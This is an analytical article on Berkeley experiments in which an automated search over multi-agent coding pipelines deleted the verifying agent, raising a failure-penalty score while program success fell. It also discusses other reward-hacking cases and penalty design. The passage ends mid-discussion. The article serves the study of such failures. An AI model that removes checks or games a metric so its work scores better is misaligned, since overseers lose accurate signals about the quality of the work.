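# When an optimiser removes the verifier: penalty avoidance in multi-agent pipelines

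## Multi-agent pipelines and the searches that redesign them

A multi-agent pipeline is a set of language-model agents with fixed roles that pass work to one another until they finish a task. Some researchers now leave the design of these pipelines to an automated search. The search edits the pipeline's code, runs each new version and keeps the versions with fewer failures. If the score penalises failures of checking and the search is allowed to change which agents are included, deleting the agent that checks can raise the score while making the finished work worse. A group at UC Berkeley reported a case of this in 2025.

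### What the agents do

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its starting prompt, its conversation so far, and the actions it can take, such as calling a tool. Several agents can therefore run on the same language model, and it is mostly the prompt that makes one a programmer and another a critic.

*Automating Algorithm Discovery*, a post by Cemri, Pan and colleagues on their Berkeley research group's blog, starts from a pipeline of three agents modelled on MetaGPT, an open-source system that imitates a software company by writing the standard procedures of each job into a prompt. A coder receives a request, such as one for a playable game of Tic-Tac-Toe, and generates the code. A tester writes tests for that code, and a reviewer then gives feedback on what the others have produced. The agents work strictly in order and pass their messages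 through a shared context.

A verifier is any agent or step that checks the work of the others. In this chain, the reviewer is the main verifier, and the tester supplies tests. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for optimising agent workflows, also counts verifiers that are not language models, such as a stage that runs unit tests or a small program that confirms that data have the required format. A verifier is meant to catch errors before other agents build on them, and to determine whether the work goes back for revision or out to the user.

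Cemri and colleagues generally found fewer failures in systems with an explicit verifier, namely MetaGPT and ChatDev (another simulated software company), but the systems ran on different tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the verifier's effect. They got better evidence by adding a step to ChatDev that checks the program against the task's overall objective. Success rose by 15.6% on ProgramDev, a set of 30 fairly easy programming tasks such as chess and Sudoku. Many existing verifiers were weak, though. Their prompts asked for thorough checking, but they did little more than confirm that the code compiled or that no "TODO" comments remained. One chess program passed ChatDev's review phases with bugs that made it unusable, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

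### One cycle of the search

In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), the Berkeley group of Cheng, Liu and colleagues ran OpenEvolve and two rival frameworks on ten computer-systems problems, one of which was designing a multi-agent pipeline. Their starting pipeline was about 400 lines of Python. OpenEvolve is an evolutionary search program that Asankhaya Sharma introduced in *OpenEvolve* (2025) as an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving code through repeated edits by language models. It keeps a population of programs, makes altered copies of some of them, and favours the copies that score well.

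1. Choose a parent. OpenEvolve keeps its programs in separate populations called islands, five of them here, and draws a parent from one. The draw leans towards programs that have already scored well, but leaves some room for others, so that an early success does not crowd out everything else.
2. Edit it. A language model, GPT-5 in these settings, reads the parent's code together with three high-scoring programs and two that differ from them, and returns changes to particular passages. The settings did not allow it to rewrite the whole file.
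3. Run it. The edited pipeline is itself a program, so OpenEvolve executes it on a set of tasks. The agents go through their exchange and leave a transcript, or trace.
4. Score it. An evaluator, which the user writes, turns the results into a number.
5. Store it. OpenEvolve files the program in a grid whose cells stand for features such as the complexity of the code, a scheme known as MAP-Elites. A newcomer competes with the program that already occupies its cell. The package documentation for OpenEvolve shows how a user can let the newcomer in on a tie.

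The cycle then repeats, up to a hundred times in this comparison. For the pipeline problem, the whole search took under two hours and cost at most 15 dollars. A person may watch and give guidance, but the loop does not require anyone to read a design before it becomes the parent of the next one.

The search edits what Yue and colleagues call the template, the reusable specification of agents, prompts and connections. The Berkeley score comes from the trace, the record of what happened when that template ran. An edit can therefore change the score by changing how well the agents work or by changing what appears in the trace. How much the search can change either one depends on its edit scope, the parts of the design it may change.

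Cheng and colleagues' table of the three frameworks lists OpenEvolve as having "no correctness gate", meaning that a program enters the archive on its score alone. ShinkaEvolve evolves only from correct programs, and GEPA runs a full evaluation only after a candidate improves on a small batch of cases. A user of OpenEvolve can still write a correctness check into the evaluator. On a cloud-scheduling problem, for instance, Cheng and colleagues had the evaluator check each candidate's syntax and interface first, and they treated any schedule that missed a deadline as invalid.

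It is less clear what such a gate would test in a pipeline of agents. A scheduler that misses its deadline is plainly wrong, but a pipeline that runs to the end and delivers a broken chess game has still worked as a program. A gate would stop it only if "correct" included the quality of the game.

### Why designers count failures

Many searches over agent designs use task success as their score. Examples in the survey by Yue and colleagues include ADAS, in which one agent writes the code of new agent systems and archives the strong ones, and AFlow, which uses tree search to explore graphs of predefined operations. Task success is what the user wants, but Yue and colleagues write that it is often "sparse, noisy, and expensive". A pipeline that fails every task scores zero whether its coder misread every request or its reviewer let through one small bug each time, so the search can't use the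 score to decide what to change next.

Cemri and colleagues wanted a signal that would show what had failed and what to change next, so they counted the failures in each trace and rewarded designs for having fewer. A design that reduces failures from nine per run to five scores better even if it still solves nothing. The search can therefore improve coordination gradually, without depending on a lucky success.

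Some experimental evidence supports giving a search more than just a total, though it comes from a different problem, the cloud-scheduling task. Cheng and colleagues varied how much information the search received about each candidate's results. The search cut costs by 7.7% with only the aggregate cost, by 13.0% with details of the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2% with a full breakdown of every trace. They attributed the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting. This is one ablation on one problem, and a scheduler's costs are much easier to measure than a conversation's faults.

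Yue and colleagues observe that the strongest systems separate the information that guides an edit from the score that decides which edits survive. These systems use comments drawn from traces to suggest changes, then use a task metric or a verifier to decide whether to keep them. The Berkeley group put the failure count into the score itself, as a penalty score that falls with each failure found in a run, so the quality of the search came to depend on how failures were counted.

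### The failure taxonomy and its annotator

The counting is based on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues built it from 150 traces of five systems working on programming and mathematics tasks. Six experts read the traces without starting from a list of expected faults. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Then, in each of three rounds, three annotators independently labelled five traces, met to settle their disagreements, and rewrote the definitions.

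By the final rounds, the three annotators' agreement averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from random labelling and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that agreement surely reflects their hours of discussion with each other. In a fairer test, annotators applied the finished definitions to two systems that had not been used to develop the taxonomy, and kappa was still high, at 0.79.

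The result is a list of 14 failure modes in three categories. The percentages below come from 1,642 traces. They add up to 100, so they are shares of the failures found, not of the runs.

| Category | Failure modes and their share of all failures |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%); disobeying the role specification (1.5%); repeating steps (15.7%); losing the conversation history (2.8%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%) |
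| Inter-agent misalignment | Resetting the conversation (2.2%); failing to ask for clarification (6.8%); drifting off the task (7.4%); withholding information (0.85%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
| Task verification | Premature termination (6.2%); no or incomplete verification (8.2%); incorrect verification (9.1%) |

Verification accounts for 23.5% of the total. Most of the traces came from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation, so the shares may differ for newer models.

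The three verification modes need exact definitions, since the rest of the story turns on them. Premature termination means that a dialogue or task ends before the agents have exchanged all the necessary information or met their objectives. No or incomplete verification is the "(partial) omission of proper checking or confirmation of task outcomes or system outputs", which may let errors spread unnoticed. Incorrect verification is a "failure to adequately validate or cross-check crucial information or decisions" in the course of the work. Here a check may well have taken place, but it was not good enough. (The practical guide at the end of the blog post lists premature termination under system design instead. The discrepancy makes no difference to a score that adds up all 14 modes.)

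Read literally, the label "no verification" covers a pipeline that has no verifier. Annotators may not apply it that way, because they would have to mark a transcript for something that isn't in it.

The annotator is a language model, because people could not read thousands of traces for a search that produces new ones every few minutes. Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model each trace along with the definitions and some examples labelled by people. It returns a yes or no for each mode, a total, a short summary, and a judgement on whether the agents completed the task. On held-out traces, it matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Without the examples, kappa was 0.58.

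The 94% somewhat overstates the annotator's reliability, since any one trace lacks most of the 14 modes and a "no" is usually right. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall was 0.77, so the model missed nearly a quarter of the failures that people had marked. Precision was 0.833, so about one in six of the failures it reported were not in the human labels. It may also confuse modes with similar symptoms. Errors of this size are tolerable in a survey of how pipelines fail, but they are more worrying in a score that guides a search. The search tries many designs and keeps the top scorers, and some of those will be designs whose failures the annotator missed.

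A low failure count in one category is also a poor guide to the quality of a whole system. On the same programming tasks and with the same underlying model, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and inter-agent misalignment and generally did better, but it had 1.56 times as many verification failures.

### Reward hacking and downstream evaluation

Reward hacking means raising a measured objective without achieving what it was meant to measure. Cheng and colleagues found it in several of their ten problems. In one, the task was to spread work evenly over the processors that serve a large model made of many "expert" parts. The search found a program that scored very well on balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. In another, the task was to copy data cheaply between cloud regions, and a candidate cut costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data. In both cases,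 a language model proposed an edit, the evaluator scored it highly, and the search kept it, which explains the result without assuming the program had a motive.

Cheng and colleagues list overfitting separately from reward hacking. An overfitted design does well on the cases used for scoring but badly on new ones. A design that has hacked its reward may be bad even on the cases that produced its high score, so testing it on new cases will not reveal the problem if they are graded with the same faulty score.

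Downstream evaluation can expose it by testing the finished work itself, separately from the score that guided the search. Yue and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a method produced a good workflow and whether the resulting system solved the task, and they note that a workflow can look plausible and still execute poorly. The MAST annotator's verdict on task completion does not count as downstream evaluation, because it is based on the transcript and not on running the code. For a pipeline that writes games, downstream evaluation means running the game to see whether it is playable.

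The gap is the difference between the improvement in the score and the improvement in downstream evaluation. When the score penalises failures found in transcripts, a gap can open even if all the annotator's labels are correct. The failure count falls when the agents make fewer mistakes, but also when the transcript no longer contains the step where mistakes used to show up.

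## The Berkeley runs in which the search removed the verifying agent

In 2025, the Berkeley group used OpenEvolve to improve a small team of programming agents. When the search could change the agents' prompts, messages and checks, the finished programs got better. When it could also change which agents were on the team, it removed the ones that checked the code, and the score went up even though the programs got worse.

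*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported the case in a short appendix in October. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng and colleagues) reprinted that appendix almost word for word. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) then described the experiment at greater length in a blog post of 15 December. The papers give success rates for the finished programs and the post gives failure scores, but no account pairs the two, so readers have to match them themselves.

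### The starting team and its score

Cemri and colleagues started from the chain of coder, tester and reviewer described earlier. The prompts were generic, and the coder's was a single sentence telling it that it was an expert Python programmer. The tasks came from ProgramDev. The group had kept these easy, with solutions widely available online, so that they could study particular failures without interference from hard programming problems.

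On six of these tasks, the annotator found 38 failures in the starting team's runs, which gave the team a score of 0.136. The formula is 1/(1 + n), where the post labels n "total failures", so a run with no failures scores 1. But the published score makes sense only if n is the average number of failures per task, since 38/6 is 6.33 and 1/7.33 is 0.136. Using all 38 failures would have given a score of 0.026.

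The post also includes template code for readers, with a different formula that gives one point for a completed task and subtracts a quarter of a point for each failure. A team with six failures per task would score below zero on that scale, so the group evidently used the first formula in its own runs.

Cemri and colleagues list some typical failures of the starting team: the coder explained instead of coding, agents drifted off the task, and they ignored each other's input. None of these is a verification failure. The post doesn't break down the 38 by type, so we can't tell how many of them the tester and reviewer accounted for.

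### The restricted search

For the first search, the group listed what OpenEvolve could change: the agents' responsibilities, the routing and format of their messages, their memory, their tools, how they verified work, and the rules for stopping. They deliberately left out the number of agents. They also describe hard constraints on the search, including a ban on removing verification.

After 46 iterations, the search had a design that scored 0.50, or one failure per run on average. Cemri and colleagues single out four edits:

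- At iteration 16, the prompts became restrictive. The search told the coder to produce only Python code, without planning, reviewing or explaining, and told the reviewer to give brief comments without writing full code.
- At iteration 22, a fourth agent called SimpleVerifier joined the end of the chain to run a fixed set of checks on the code and the tests.
- At iteration 30, agents began addressing messages to particular colleagues, where previously everyone had read everything. The reviewer could now send work back to the coder and tester or on to the verifier.
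- At iteration 46, the reviewer began checking that the code and tests were valid Python before it called the language model. The check takes about a millisecond, against about five seconds for the model call.

The post is inconsistent about which edit mattered most. It calls the new prompts the "single most impactful change", but earlier it credits the biggest gains to structured verification and explicit communication, "not clever prompt tweaks". An ablation, removing one edit at a time and rerunning the agents, could have settled this, but the group doesn't report one.

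The improved design was not especially rigorous either, judging by the printed code. The reviewer's routing rule checks for the words "fail" or "error" anywhere in the review, so a review that reads "no errors found" would send good work back. The reviewer also sees only the first 2,000 characters of the program and the first 2,000 of the tests, which is unlikely to cover a whole chess game. If the call to the language model fails, the reviewer reports a pass as long as the code and tests are valid Python, so a program could pass review without any model having read it.

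Cemri and colleagues give slightly different figures for the improvement within the post. They describe the starting team as having "~7" failures per run in one place and "7+" in another, and they claim seven times fewer failures after the search. Their own count falls from 6.33 to about 1, a factor of 6.3. The difference is only rounding, and an 84% drop in recorded failures is still large.

A more serious inconsistency concerns the edit scope. If the number of agents was fixed, the search should not have been able to add a fourth at iteration 22. Perhaps the group had frozen only the number of copies of each role, so the search could still add a new kind of agent. Whatever the explanation, the restricted search and the next one are less clearly distinct than the post suggests.

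### The search that could change the team

Cemri and colleagues then let the search change the number of agents and how they were combined. It started from the same three roles and produced a team that, as printed in the post, consists of two coders.

The group describes this as removing "the verification agent", after which there were no more verification-related errors. The score "quickly" reached about 0.5, which they say was close to the "SOTA baseline" (the state of the art), presumably the 0.50 design from the restricted search. They add that the resulting code did worse in downstream evaluation, though the post gives no figure. In the papers, they say the search dropped verification once it could because the score penalised verification failures.

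The team printed in the post has lost its tester as well as its reviewer and gained a second coder, and each of these changes could have affected the programs. The second coder could have repaired the first one's work or damaged it, and the post does not describe what it did. Because the experiment compares a team that had some checking with a team that had no checking and an extra programmer, it can't measure how much harm came from losing the reviewer alone.

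The rule against removing verification cannot have been in force during this run, because the search removed the verifier. If it was in force during the restricted search, the group both made the team editable and dropped the ban on removing verification between the two searches. Cemri and colleagues conclude that a search without enough constraints will optimise the metric and not the system. That conclusion holds in either case, since the fixed team and the ban were both constraints, but the comparison does not establish which one had kept the verifier in place.

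The matching scores of about 0.5 may mean quite different things for the two teams. *Let the Barbarians In* and the post both treat the failure count as a common measure for teams of any shape. But according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that learn when to consult a stronger model, several failure modes in the same taxonomy can occur only if agents communicate. Comparisons of failure profiles therefore have to take into account how the agents in each setting communicated. An annotator has many more places to find a fault in a chain of four agents passing work back and forth than in a team of two coders.

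It's hard to tell how often the search removed the verifier, because the post shows one final design and does not report how many runs produced something similar. In their October paper, Cheng and colleagues write that "some candidates" in the multi-agent runs bypassed a required stage in the algorithm and scored higher for it. *Let the Barbarians In*, also by Cheng and colleagues, seems to describe the same behaviour, but places the bypassed stage in the evaluation pipeline, which scores the agents' work and is not part of it. Neither paper makes clear whether these candidates include the team without a verifier. The removal was at least not a one-off, because Kadakia, Cemri and colleagues, in a follow-up post on the group's blog, describe it again in the early runs of an experiment on olympiad mathematics.

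### Success rates under three edit scopes

The missing downstream figure is in the appendices of the two papers. Cheng and colleagues ran three configurations, each with a different edit scope, and compared the resulting teams with the starting team on a benchmark they call ProgramDev-v1.

| What the search could change | Main result of the search | Programs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting team) | – | 40% |
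| Agent definitions and communication | Better context management | 47% |
| Verification and communication flows, using GPT-5 | New verification and communication flows | 53% |
| Number and types of agents | Verification removed | 30% |

The team without verification thus performed 10 percentage points worse than the team the search had started from and 23 points worse than the best design.

The two-coder team in the post is probably the team in the last row. The edit scope is the same, and in both accounts the search removed the verifier and the programs got worse. If they are the same team, the penalty score rose from 0.136 to about 0.5 while the success rate fell from 40% to 30%. The restricted search is harder to place. Its 0.50 design has a new verifier and new message routing, which fits the third row best, but it also has rewritten agent prompts, which fit the second. If it belongs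 in the third row, two teams with nearly the same penalty score differed by 23 percentage points in success rate.

The drop in success rate from the starting team to the team without verification may be due to chance. Cemri and colleagues used 30 ProgramDev tasks for each programming system in their taxonomy paper. If ProgramDev-v1 is the same size, the four rates correspond to 12, 14, 16 and 9 successful programs, which match the published percentages after rounding, and the drop is three programs. If the two groups of 30 are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points, so chance alone would produce a difference that large quite often. The 23-point difference from the best design is better evidence, but it is still a little under two standard errors. Results for each task would allow a sharper comparison, because all the teams presumably faced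 the same tasks, but the appendices contain only the totals.

Removing the verifying agent plausibly made the programs worse than the original team's, but the numerical evidence for this is weak. There is stronger evidence that the search greatly improved the score without improving the programs. If the score measured what the group wanted, a design that cut recorded failures by more than 80% should have produced many more working programs, and nothing in the results suggests an increase.

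The appendices also leave out how the group judged success. For the taxonomy paper, Cemri and colleagues had people check whether ChatDev and MetaGPT completed their ProgramDev tasks, and they may have done the same here. If they instead used the annotator's verdict on task completion, the 30% would depend on the transcript, though it would then be odd for the same annotator to find so few failures in that team's runs. It is also unclear whether the final test included the six tasks used for scoring.

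The appendices mention GPT-5 only for the configuration that reached 53%, and don't specify whether it proposed the edits or also powered the agents. Part of the difference between 47% and 53% could therefore come from the model rather than the wider edit scope. People have also achieved gains of similar size by hand. Cemri and colleagues had earlier changed ChatDev so that its "CEO" agent always had the final say, because another agent had been ending conversations without the CEO's agreement, and task success rose by 9.4%.

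### The "7% improvement"

Both papers also include a summary table that lists the result for this problem as a "7% improvement on ProgramDev". Cheng and colleagues do not define the figure. It most likely refers to the rise from 40% to 47% under the narrowest edit scope, which is seven percentage points, or 17.5% in relative terms. If so, the table omits both the better result of 53% and the ten-point loss in one configuration.

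The 7% probably dates from the October work. Cheng and colleagues updated several other rows of the table for *Let the Barbarians In*, including the speed-up for balancing expert models across processors, which rose from 2× to 13×. They left the multi-agent row unchanged, even though they had rerun that problem by then.

### Repeated runs

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng and colleagues ran each of three search frameworks on the multi-agent problem three times with GPT-5 and then three times with Gemini 3. Their table gives the mean and standard deviation of each set of three runs and lists a human-designed system for comparison.

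| Framework | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.333 ± 0.15 | 0.188 ± 0.02 |
| GEPA | 0.290 ± 0.00 | 0.206 ± 0.01 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.271 ± 0.11 | 0.243 ± 0.02 |
| Human-designed system | 0.380 | 0.380 |

All six averages are below the human figure. The 0.50 in the blog post looks like a very good run by comparison. It is just over one standard deviation above OpenEvolve's mean with GPT-5, so another run of the same search might well produce 0.25.

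That comparison is valid only if the numbers measure the same thing, and the paper does not make clear whether they do. The repeated results are most likely penalty scores, because the appendix that contains the success rates also defines the evaluator's score for this problem as 1/(1 + failures). On that reading, OpenEvolve's average of 0.333 corresponds to about two failures per run, and the human system's 0.380 to about 1.6. The caption describes the results as coming from "downstream benchmarks", which would suggest success rates. But if 0.333 were a success rate, the best framework would on average have lowered the team's success rate from the 40% it started with, which is hard to reconcile with an advertised improvement of 7%. A single system also cannot succeed on 38% of 30 tasks, because 11 successes make 36.7% and 12 make 40%.

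Even if the formula is the same, the conditions may differ. Cheng and colleagues explain in the October paper that different students ran the case studies in parallel over the summer of 2025, sometimes with widely different settings. The repeated runs used each framework's default configuration. The human system's score of 0.380 is also hard to explain, because the starting team in the post was itself adapted from a human design, MetaGPT, and scored only 0.136. Either the 0.380 belongs to a much better system, which the table does not name, or the two sets of runs used different tasks or models.

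Cheng and colleagues suggest treating their October results as a lower bound, since better settings and frameworks should improve on them. That reading is harder to accept for a penalty score that depends on a fallible annotator than for a cost that a simulator can measure. The 0.50 design was the best of dozens of candidates, and at one failure per run, its score depends on about six failure labels. One more label would have lowered it to 0.46, and one fewer would have raised it to 0.55. Some of that score is probably luck, so the same design would likely score a little lower if run again.

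The table of repeated runs also omits the edit scope, which matters more here than any difference in settings. OpenEvolve's results with GPT-5 have the highest average and the widest spread. If the search could change the team in those runs, one of the high scores could have come from another design without a verifier, and readers could not tell from the average alone.

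## Why removing a check can score better than passing it

The Berkeley score, 1/(1 + n), depends only on n, the average number of failures that the annotator found per run. The starting team had 6.33 failures per run and scored 0.136, while a team with one failure per run would score 0.50. The formula has no term for whether the program works, so a team that delivers a broken chess game would get the maximum score of 1 if the annotator found no failures in its transcript.

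### What the formula rewards

According to Cemri and colleagues, the worst possible score is 1/15, for a run in which all 14 MAST failure modes appear at least once. The annotator returns only true or false for each mode, so a mode adds at most one to a run's count, and ten careless reviews in one run lower the score no more than one does.

Removing a failure raises the score more when fewer failures remain. Removing one failure per run adds about 0.02 to the score of the starting team, which has 6.33, but 0.17 for a team with two and 0.50 for a team with one. Suppose a verifier accounts for 1.2 failures per run, which disappear when the search deletes it. The deletion adds less than 0.03 to the starting team's score, but 0.22 to the score of a team with two failures. Deleting the verifier therefore raises the score by more as the search fixes the team's other faults.

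Low failure counts are only weakly linked to working programs, so the score needs a success term. For their taxonomy paper, Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT without telling the annotator which were which. Adding up their rates for the 14 failure modes gives an average of 1.0 failures in ChatDev's successful runs and 1.35 in its failed ones, or about 0.50 and 0.43 on the 1/(1 + n) scale. For MetaGPT, the averages are 1.1 and 1.3 failures. The samples are small, probably 30 runs for each system, but they suggest that a team could improve its score a great deal without solving many more tasks.

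Verification failures are an especially poor guide to whether a run will fail. The annotator marked "no or incomplete verification" in 16.7% of MetaGPT's successful runs and only 5.6% of its failed ones. There were so few runs that this difference amounts to one or two transcripts, but Cemri and colleagues also conclude that verification failures are often non-fatal. Not recognising when to stop appeared only in failed runs, yet the score gives both kinds of failure the same weight.

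### When removal pays

The Berkeley papers attribute the removal to the penalty on verification failures, but they don't state a general condition for when removal improves the score. The condition derived here comes instead from a simplified model with invented numbers. The model's score is a sum of rewards and penalties, which is easier to follow than 1/(1 + n).

Take a pipeline with a verifier and the same pipeline without one, and assume that everything else in the score stays equal. Six quantities matter:

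- q: the expected number of verification failures reported per run
- c: the penalty for each of them
- k: the cost of running the check, if the score includes costs
- m: the penalty for having no check
- w: the weight on task success
- D: the loss of success when the verifier goes

If the pipeline with the verifier succeeds at rate P, it scores wP − qc − k. Without the verifier, it scores w(P − D) − m. The second score is higher when

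qc + k > m + wD

The left side is the number of points the pipeline loses by keeping the verifier, and the right side is the number it loses by dropping it. The table starts from q = 1.2, c = 0.25, D = 0.2, w = 1 and k = 0.

| Case | Cost of keeping the check | Cost of removing it | Does removal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a missing check (m = 0) | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Missing check penalised (m = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.45 | No |
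| The same, with c doubled to 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Stricter verifier (q = 2, D = 0.3, m = 0) | 0.50 | 0.30 | Yes |

In the first case, the pipeline fails 20 more tasks in every hundred and its score rises by 0.10.

The q of 1.2 is within the range that Cemri and colleagues found with open-source models. In 100 runs of MetaGPT on programming tasks, the annotator marked the three verification modes 130 times with Qwen2.5-Coder and 137 times with CodeLlama. For ChatDev, the totals were 29 and 161. Some of these were premature terminations, which might remain without the verifier. Excluding them, q is 0.83 and 1.11 for MetaGPT and 0.28 and 1.36 for ChatDev. With the other values from the first row of the table, removing the verifier scores better once q exceeds 0.8, as it does in three of the four systems. The values of D are still guesses, and a pipeline built on a stronger model may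 have a much lower q.

A designer who sees many verification failures may raise the penalty c in the hope that the search will improve the verifier. A larger c rewards improving the verifier, but it rewards deleting it more. Halving q from 1.2 to 0.6 reduces the penalty by 0.6c, while deletion reduces it by 1.2c. Deletion is also a much simpler edit. In the code shown in the blog post, each agent is one line in the list of team members, whereas a good test of a chess program needs the rules of chess. Doubling c can even make an existing penalty for having no check too small to prevent deletion, as the third row shows.

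A stricter verifier raises both q and D, and the incentive to remove it grows when c times the rise in q is greater than w times the rise in D. In the last row of the table, the stricter verifier prevents more task failures (D rises from 0.2 to 0.3), yet the gain from deleting it doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. How far q rises depends on what the score counts. If the score drops for every bug the verifier reports, a verifier that finds more bugs raises q directly. MAST instead records faults in the checking, so a verifier that checks thoroughly might lower q. But strict verifiers also send work back more often, and each extra round gives the annotator more review text in which to find faults.

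If the penalty m for having no check is at least the maximum possible value of qc + k, removing the check can't raise the score unless it also improves success. Each of the three verification modes counts at most once per run, so with c at 0.25 and k at zero, an m of 0.75 is enough. This assumes that removing the verifier affects only those three modes. If it also reduces other failures, q has to include them, and a safe value for m rises to 3.5, which covers all 14 modes.

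Putting a larger weight w on success can also protect the verifier, but the designer would have to know D to set it. In the example, any w above 1.5 is enough, but if the verifier saved only two tasks in a hundred, w would have to exceed 15. The search also has to detect the loss in a small sample. On six tasks, a true fall in success from 40% to 30% means only 0.6 fewer successes on average, so many evaluations would show no fall.

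The Berkeley score sets both w and m to zero. Removing the verifier then raises the score whenever it eliminates at least one verification failure and adds no others, however useful the verifier was. This holds even though the score is 1/(1 + n) rather than a simple sum, because any fall in n raises it.

Reinforcement learning offers a more extreme case of penalties without a reward for success. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with penalties for breaking procedural rules, such as changing something before reading it. When they removed the reward for completing the task and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every training run. The agent could avoid all penalties by doing nothing, which they call the "inaction trap". Their results varied widely with larger models, so they rely on the pattern rather than exact magnitudes. The mechanism is similar to the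 Berkeley case, where a team without a verifier could not lose points for verifying badly.

Li and Shi recommend keeping the outcome reward and pairing each penalty with a credit for correct behaviour. In the condition above, a credit for running the check has the same effect as m, since it widens the difference between having a check and not having one.

Another of their rules, "penalize commission, never omission", concerns penalties for lack of progress, which an agent can escape by taking no further steps. A designer can use m without this problem by attaching it to an action, such as handing over a program that no agent has checked. Li and Shi similarly penalise an agent for submitting an untested change. A pipeline could still escape the penalty by handing over nothing, so the score also needs a reward for success.

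### The two published templates

Both of the Berkeley group's posts include template scoring code with a term for success. The first template, from Cemri and colleagues, gives a point for a completed task and subtracts 0.25 for each failure. In the follow-up post on olympiad mathematics, Kadakia and colleagues return to 1/(1 + n) and multiply it by 1.2 if the answer is correct.

| Run | First template | Second template |
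|---|---|---|
| Correct, no failures | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Correct, one failure | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Correct, five failures | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, no failures | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, one failure | −0.25 | 0.50 |

Under the first template, the reward for a correct run equals the penalty for four failures. A correct run with five failures therefore scores −0.25, less than a wrong run with no failures, which scores 0.

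The success term in this template has another weakness, because it relies on the annotator's verdict on task completion. A reviewer's complaint may be the clearest sign in the transcript that a program is unfinished, and removing the reviewer also removes the complaint. The measured D could then be close to zero even though the real loss is large. The template protects the verifier through a separate rule rather than through the score, by skipping any design whose settings switch verification off.

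Cemri and colleagues also suggest subtracting a deduction, k in the condition above, when a good design uses too many tokens. Limiting token use is reasonable, but a reviewer that calls a language model uses tokens in every run, so the deduction makes removing the reviewer more attractive.

The second template gives even less weight to success. A correct run with one failure scores 0.6, below the 1.0 for a wrong run with no failures. The bonus makes up for one extra failure only if the wrong run already has more than four failures. The template can also deduct 0.01 for every agent beyond the fourth, which is another small k. Its scoring function receives the verification result but never uses it, so m is zero.

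In the mathematics experiment, however, the annotator knew whether each answer was correct. It may therefore have recorded at least one failure in most of the wrong runs, perhaps for incorrect verification. One failure is enough to reverse the comparison, since a wrong run with one failure scores 0.5 and a correct run with one failure scores 0.6. A correct run with two failures would still lose, with a score of 0.4. Kadakia and colleagues don't report how much the annotator's knowledge changed the counts. They warn that, without information about accuracy, a search that minimises failures can drift towards "compliance behaviors that do not improve correctness". They also locked the verifier in place for these runs, so whether it stayed did not depend on the score.

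### Why the label for missing verification did not prevent it

MAST has a failure mode called "no or incomplete verification", and a team of two coders with no reviewer seems to fit it. If the annotator had marked that mode in every run, m would have equalled c. Yet Cemri and colleagues write that verification errors disappeared once the search removed the verifier. They don't explain why, so any explanation is a hypothesis.

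The mark for having no verification may have been too small a penalty to matter. Each failure mode counts at most once per run, so a team with no verification gets one mark, while a team with a poor verifier can get up to three. If the score counts only failures, removing the verifier improves it whenever the verifier was producing more than one verification failure per run. MetaGPT's averages of 1.30 and 1.37 with the open-source models are just above that level. But removal would then improve the score only slightly, and this explanation conflicts with the group's statement that no verification errors remained.

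The smaller team may also have had fewer failures of other kinds. If the two-coder team ran on the same tasks, its score of about 0.5 means it had about 5.3 fewer failures per run than the starting team. The three verification modes can account for at most three of these, so at least 2.3 must have come from the other two categories. Avoiding verification errors therefore can't explain the whole rise in the score. Six of the 14 modes concern coordination, and two coders with the same job have less to coordinate than a coder, a tester and a reviewer. The search could presumably still edit the prompts too, and tighter prompts had already reduced failures in the restricted search. The published results can't separate the effect of the smaller team from the effect of any prompt changes.

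A score of 0.5 corresponds to one failure per run, so the two-coder team could in principle have been marked down for "no or incomplete verification" every time. A breakdown of the team's failures by mode would show whether it was, but the post doesn't give one.

If the group's statement is literally true, the most likely explanation is that the annotator did not treat a check as required. It receives one team's transcript at a time, which doesn't show that an earlier version of the team had a reviewer. Two programmers who write code and finish may look like a complete team.

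Some evidence counts against a strong version of this hypothesis. Cemri and colleagues also applied the annotator to AG2's MathChat, in which a student agent works with an assistant that can run Python. The standard version has no verifier agent, but the annotator still recorded between 0.37 and 0.67 verification failures per run, depending on the benchmark. These figures include premature terminations, and the assistant's prompt includes an instruction to correct invalid results, so the case isn't a perfect match. Still, it suggests that the annotator sometimes, though far from always, records poor checking in a team without a verifier.

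To test this directly, someone could run the two-coder team on a hundred tasks, have the annotator label the transcripts, and count how often it marks missing verification. Cemri and colleagues report an average annotation cost of about $1.80 per transcript, so the labelling would cost roughly $180.

### Firms that avoid auditing themselves

The economics of law enforcement has a close parallel. In the 1990s, the Coors Brewing Company paid for an expensive environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department then used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the review. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to show why firms may prefer not to investigate.

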